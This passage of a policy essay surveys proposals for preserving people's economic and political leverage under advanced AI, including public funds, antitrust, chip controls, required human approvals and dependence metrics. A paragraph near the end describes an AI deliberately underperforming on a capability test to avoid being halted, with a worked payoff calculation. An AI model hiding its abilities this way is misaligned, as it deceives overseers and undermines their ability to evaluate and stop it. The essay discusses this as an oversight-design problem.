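Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, and Russia's experience shows why. From 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them into funds that collapsed. Ownership soon became highly concentrated. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from moving their wealth elsewhere if they distrusted the government.

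In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. South Africa's constitution already includes rights to housing, food and social security, within the state's resources. In 2000 Irene Grootboom helped win a landmark ruling that the government's housing policy had neglected people in desperate need. The ruling pushed the government to change its policy, but courts could not make sure that it built her a house, and she was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

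### What the Norwegian and Alaskan funds suggest

Drago and Laine also propose a public fund that would own part of highly automated companies and pay a set percentage to citizens. Norway and Alaska have used oil money to build the best-known funds of this kind.

Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per resident. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year on average, or about $10,500 per resident. The money goes into the general budget, so Norwegians receive public services rather than a dividend. The spending limit is a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001 and could change.

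Alaska's fund held roughly $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 protects the money paid into the fund, but only ordinary law governs the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's supreme court upheld his decision and ruled that the legislature had to approve money for the dividend each year.

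Two years later, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the larger payments, but the legislature mostly refused. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so the dividend competes with schools and other services for the same money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, though it bought less than a third as much.

Alaska's experience suggests that a constitution can protect a fund for decades while politicians reduce what people get from it. Both funds also benefited from citizens who could still vote and work.

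A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying one person $20,000 a year from a 4% return takes $500,000. Doing this for every American would take about $170 trillion, more than twice the value of all listed American companies at the end of 2025. A fund could become that large after the growth some economists expect from full automation, but it could not replace most people's wages soon.

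Countries without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does, but they would rely on foreign governments to respect their ownership. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves. The freeze was a response to a war, but it shows that a country can lose access to assets abroad.

### The objection that people would depend more on the state

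Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A worker today can leave one employer for another, and the government wants that worker's taxes. Someone living on public payments would have no other payer to turn to and little to withhold from the government.

A government can use this power without cutting anyone's income. In Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, supporters of the ruling party set up stands near polling stations to scan the benefit cards of voters hoping for a reward. Many of these voters relied on subsidised food. They could still vote in secret, but they had good reason to worry about what the government knew.

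People would also be trusting the state to resist pressure from the AI companies that supplied its revenue. In the earlier example, the binding deal for 60 becomes another promise, this time made by the government instead of the owners.

One reply is that people without wages or payments would be even worse off, since they could not afford to organise. This is a good reason to pay people, but it does not make the payments secure.

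The design of the payment can reduce the danger. If a law gives everyone the same amount automatically, a government cannot withhold one critic's payment without breaking the law, and cutting the payment for everyone gives them all the same grievance. Conditional benefits are easier to use as a threat because an official can decide that a particular person no longer qualifies.

Spreading income across several sources would also help. If someone receives $20,000 from one agency, that agency can threaten to withhold all of it. If four independent funds pay $5,000 each, no single fund can threaten to withhold more than a quarter. The person could also own some assets privately, though the same courts and police would have to protect all of these claims.

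Another answer is to give people more control over the state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations that people cannot follow. Drago and Laine want courts and legislatures to work faster, because a president or prime minister who used AI could otherwise act long before anyone could object.

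Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Ordinary people would then sit in parliament without owing their seats to donors or parties. They would know less about lawmaking, but Carvalho thinks expertise will matter less once AI can supply it. They could then depend heavily on AI advice, so the source of that advice would matter as much as how they were chosen.

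The objection is right that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state. That is a strong reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it does little to justify leaving people without an income.

### Bargaining over how employers use AI

Workers who are still needed can bargain over automation before it happens. In 1960, the union of US West Coast dockworkers accepted new machinery in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. This was close to the binding deal in the example, because employers paid while the union could still stop the ports.

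The agreement protected existing members, but people who might have become dockworkers later received nothing, and the number of jobs fell as shipping containers spread. A permanent stake in the ports might have done more for later generations, but the workers would have had to give up some immediate pay.

After a three-day strike in 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts negotiated a contract that bars fully automated equipment and sets conditions for partly automated machines. The contract runs until September 2030 and preserves their ability to strike, at least until the next negotiation. In the meantime, employers can move cargo through other ports or develop machines to introduce later.

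A legal right to be consulted depends less on the power to strike. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A conciliation committee settles disputes. The council cannot use this right to ban automation altogether. It also represents only people who still work for the employer, so an employer that needed no staff would have no works council.

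### Competition policy

Carvalho's main proposal is to use competition policy to limit companies' political power as well as high prices. This was one aim of the first US federal antitrust law, passed in 1890, when legislators feared that companies such as Standard Oil would dominate the government.

Regulators often judge a merger by adding up the squares of the market shares of all the companies in an industry. An industry split equally among four companies scores 2,500. If two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750, which would concern a regulator. But if a leading AI company buys a power company, neither industry's score changes, even though the buyer now controls more of the economy.

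Carvalho wants regulators to trace who controls which companies across industries. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of each of ten $10 billion companies. Each of those buys 51% of ten $1 billion companies. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to about 30% of their profits.

Competition among AI providers would help customers and smaller countries, because a provider could not raise its prices or cut them off as easily. It would do less for workers, because cheaper AI lowers the most an employer will pay a person to do the same job, and strong competition may push companies to automate sooner. Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying against such rules, and thinks the public may need help from a rival part of the elite.

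### Control of computing

Governments can also control AI through the specialised chips it needs. Few companies can make these chips, so a government can restrict their sale, license large data centres or require a way to shut them down. This could preserve people's ability to penalise AI systems even after those systems no longer depended on their work.

Mohseni warns that the leverage belongs to whoever controls the supply. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its powerful chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government was using its control over chip exports to raise money for itself. Most of the world's people had no say in the decision, and American citizens had only an indirect one.

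A licence that several independent bodies had to renew would spread this leverage more widely. It would still fail if rivals built their own supply chains, if AI learned to do more with fewer chips, or if robots could make and protect the chips without human help.

Carvalho also wants democracies outside the United States to build their own advanced AI, so that American companies cannot cut them off or take most of the profits. Many of the projects he lists use chips from Nvidia, an American company, so they would reduce this dependence without ending it. They would also protect governments more directly than citizens. Profits from a country's own AI could help an undemocratic government stay in power, as oil profits may have done.

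### Wider access to AI tools

Drago and Laine doubt that laws and redistribution would last on their own, because they expect incentives to shape institutions in the long run, so they would try to keep people economically useful. Under their proposal, developers would build tools that help people work, and individuals and small businesses could run AI on their own computers and train it on their own knowledge. This would give more people time to earn money and acquire a stake in the AI economy.

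They accept that this would only delay the problem. In April 2025 they expected the delay to last at least a few years, but AI agents have since become much better at paid freelance projects. A tool that helps a worker today can also record how the worker does the job, which makes the next tool better at replacing them.

In the longer term, Drago and Laine hope that each person will have an AI agent that knows their judgement and taste and earns money for them. But other people could run copies of similar agents, so most of the income would again go to whoever owned the computers. A person would earn more only if their agent offered something others could not copy, such as private data or that person's reputation.

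Wide access to AI could also help criminals and terrorists. Drago and Laine take this risk seriously, partly because an attack could lead governments to give a few people control of AI. They favour funding defences such as better cybersecurity, screening synthetic DNA orders and monitoring wastewater for disease. If those defences did not keep up with AI, governments would probably restrict access, and the protection it offers would disappear.

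### Required human roles

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could require human oversight of critical decisions. In government and the armed forces, such laws could preserve people's ability to refuse orders even when machines can do the work.

A law requiring human approval for the use of armed drones offers more protection when more people have to approve. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to clear a square has to worry about how many will refuse. If the law requires only one person to approve the actions of every 1,000 drones, the ruler needs ten people for a force of the same size and can choose the most loyal. Requiring approval from several units and an independent judge would protect people better, but it would be slower.

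People in these roles need enough time and information to say no. An official who has to decide on an AI recommendation every 30 seconds is likely to approve nearly all of them.

Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, running companies or sitting on boards. This would keep legal control with people, but a human director could still follow an AI's advice on everything. The ban would also rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein think would give AI a reason to stay at peace with people.

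Kulveit and colleagues expect most restrictions of this kind to be temporary. The more a restriction holds back companies and countries, the more they gain by avoiding it. Restrictions would be hardest to keep in a war, because a government that feared defeat would have a strong reason to remove people from any decision where they slowed its weapons down.

### Measuring dependence and influence

To act in time, people need to know when their leverage is weakening. Mohseni recommends measuring both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still depends on people.

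Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In politics, they would track the role of AI in courts, lawmaking and security forces, and whether voters can still change what governments do. Some of this would be hard to measure, because a manager may sign a decision that an AI system effectively made.

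Mohseni also warns against halting AI automatically when a test shows that it has become too capable, because the AI would then have a reason to do badly on the test. Suppose it values continued development at 100, would lose 10 by hiding its ability, and has a 30% chance of being caught. Hiding would still gain it 70 on average, far more than the 10 it would lose. Even an AI that cared about people might do this if it valued continued development.

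Measures of dependence may be harder for an AI to fake. A government can inspect a chip factory or power station to see how many people it needs. Companies could still mislead inspectors, so the results would be most useful if several independent bodies collected them.

### What has become law or official policy

Governments have adopted parts of some of these proposals, often for other reasons.

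| Proposal | Closest law or policy by late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | France and Britain tax some digital companies' revenue | A tax on AI use itself |
| Shared capital | The United States puts $1,000 in an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 | Older people, further payments and a ban on selling |
| Control of computing | The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022 | A public share in the benefits or the decisions |
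| Human ownership and management | Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood; Delaware requires company directors to be people | Limits on how far human directors can defer to AI |
| Human roles in government | EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions with serious effects on people | A guarantee that the human reviewer has real influence |
| Human roles in the armed forces | A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | A requirement that a person approve each attack |
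| Measuring dependence | New York has asked companies since 2025 whether automation contributed to mass layoffs | Evidence on jobs that companies never create |

The American investment accounts are the nearest thing here to universal basic capital, but they are small. If the investments earned 5% a year above inflation, the government's $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18.

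The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, goes further than most of these laws on human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly to reduce the burden on business.
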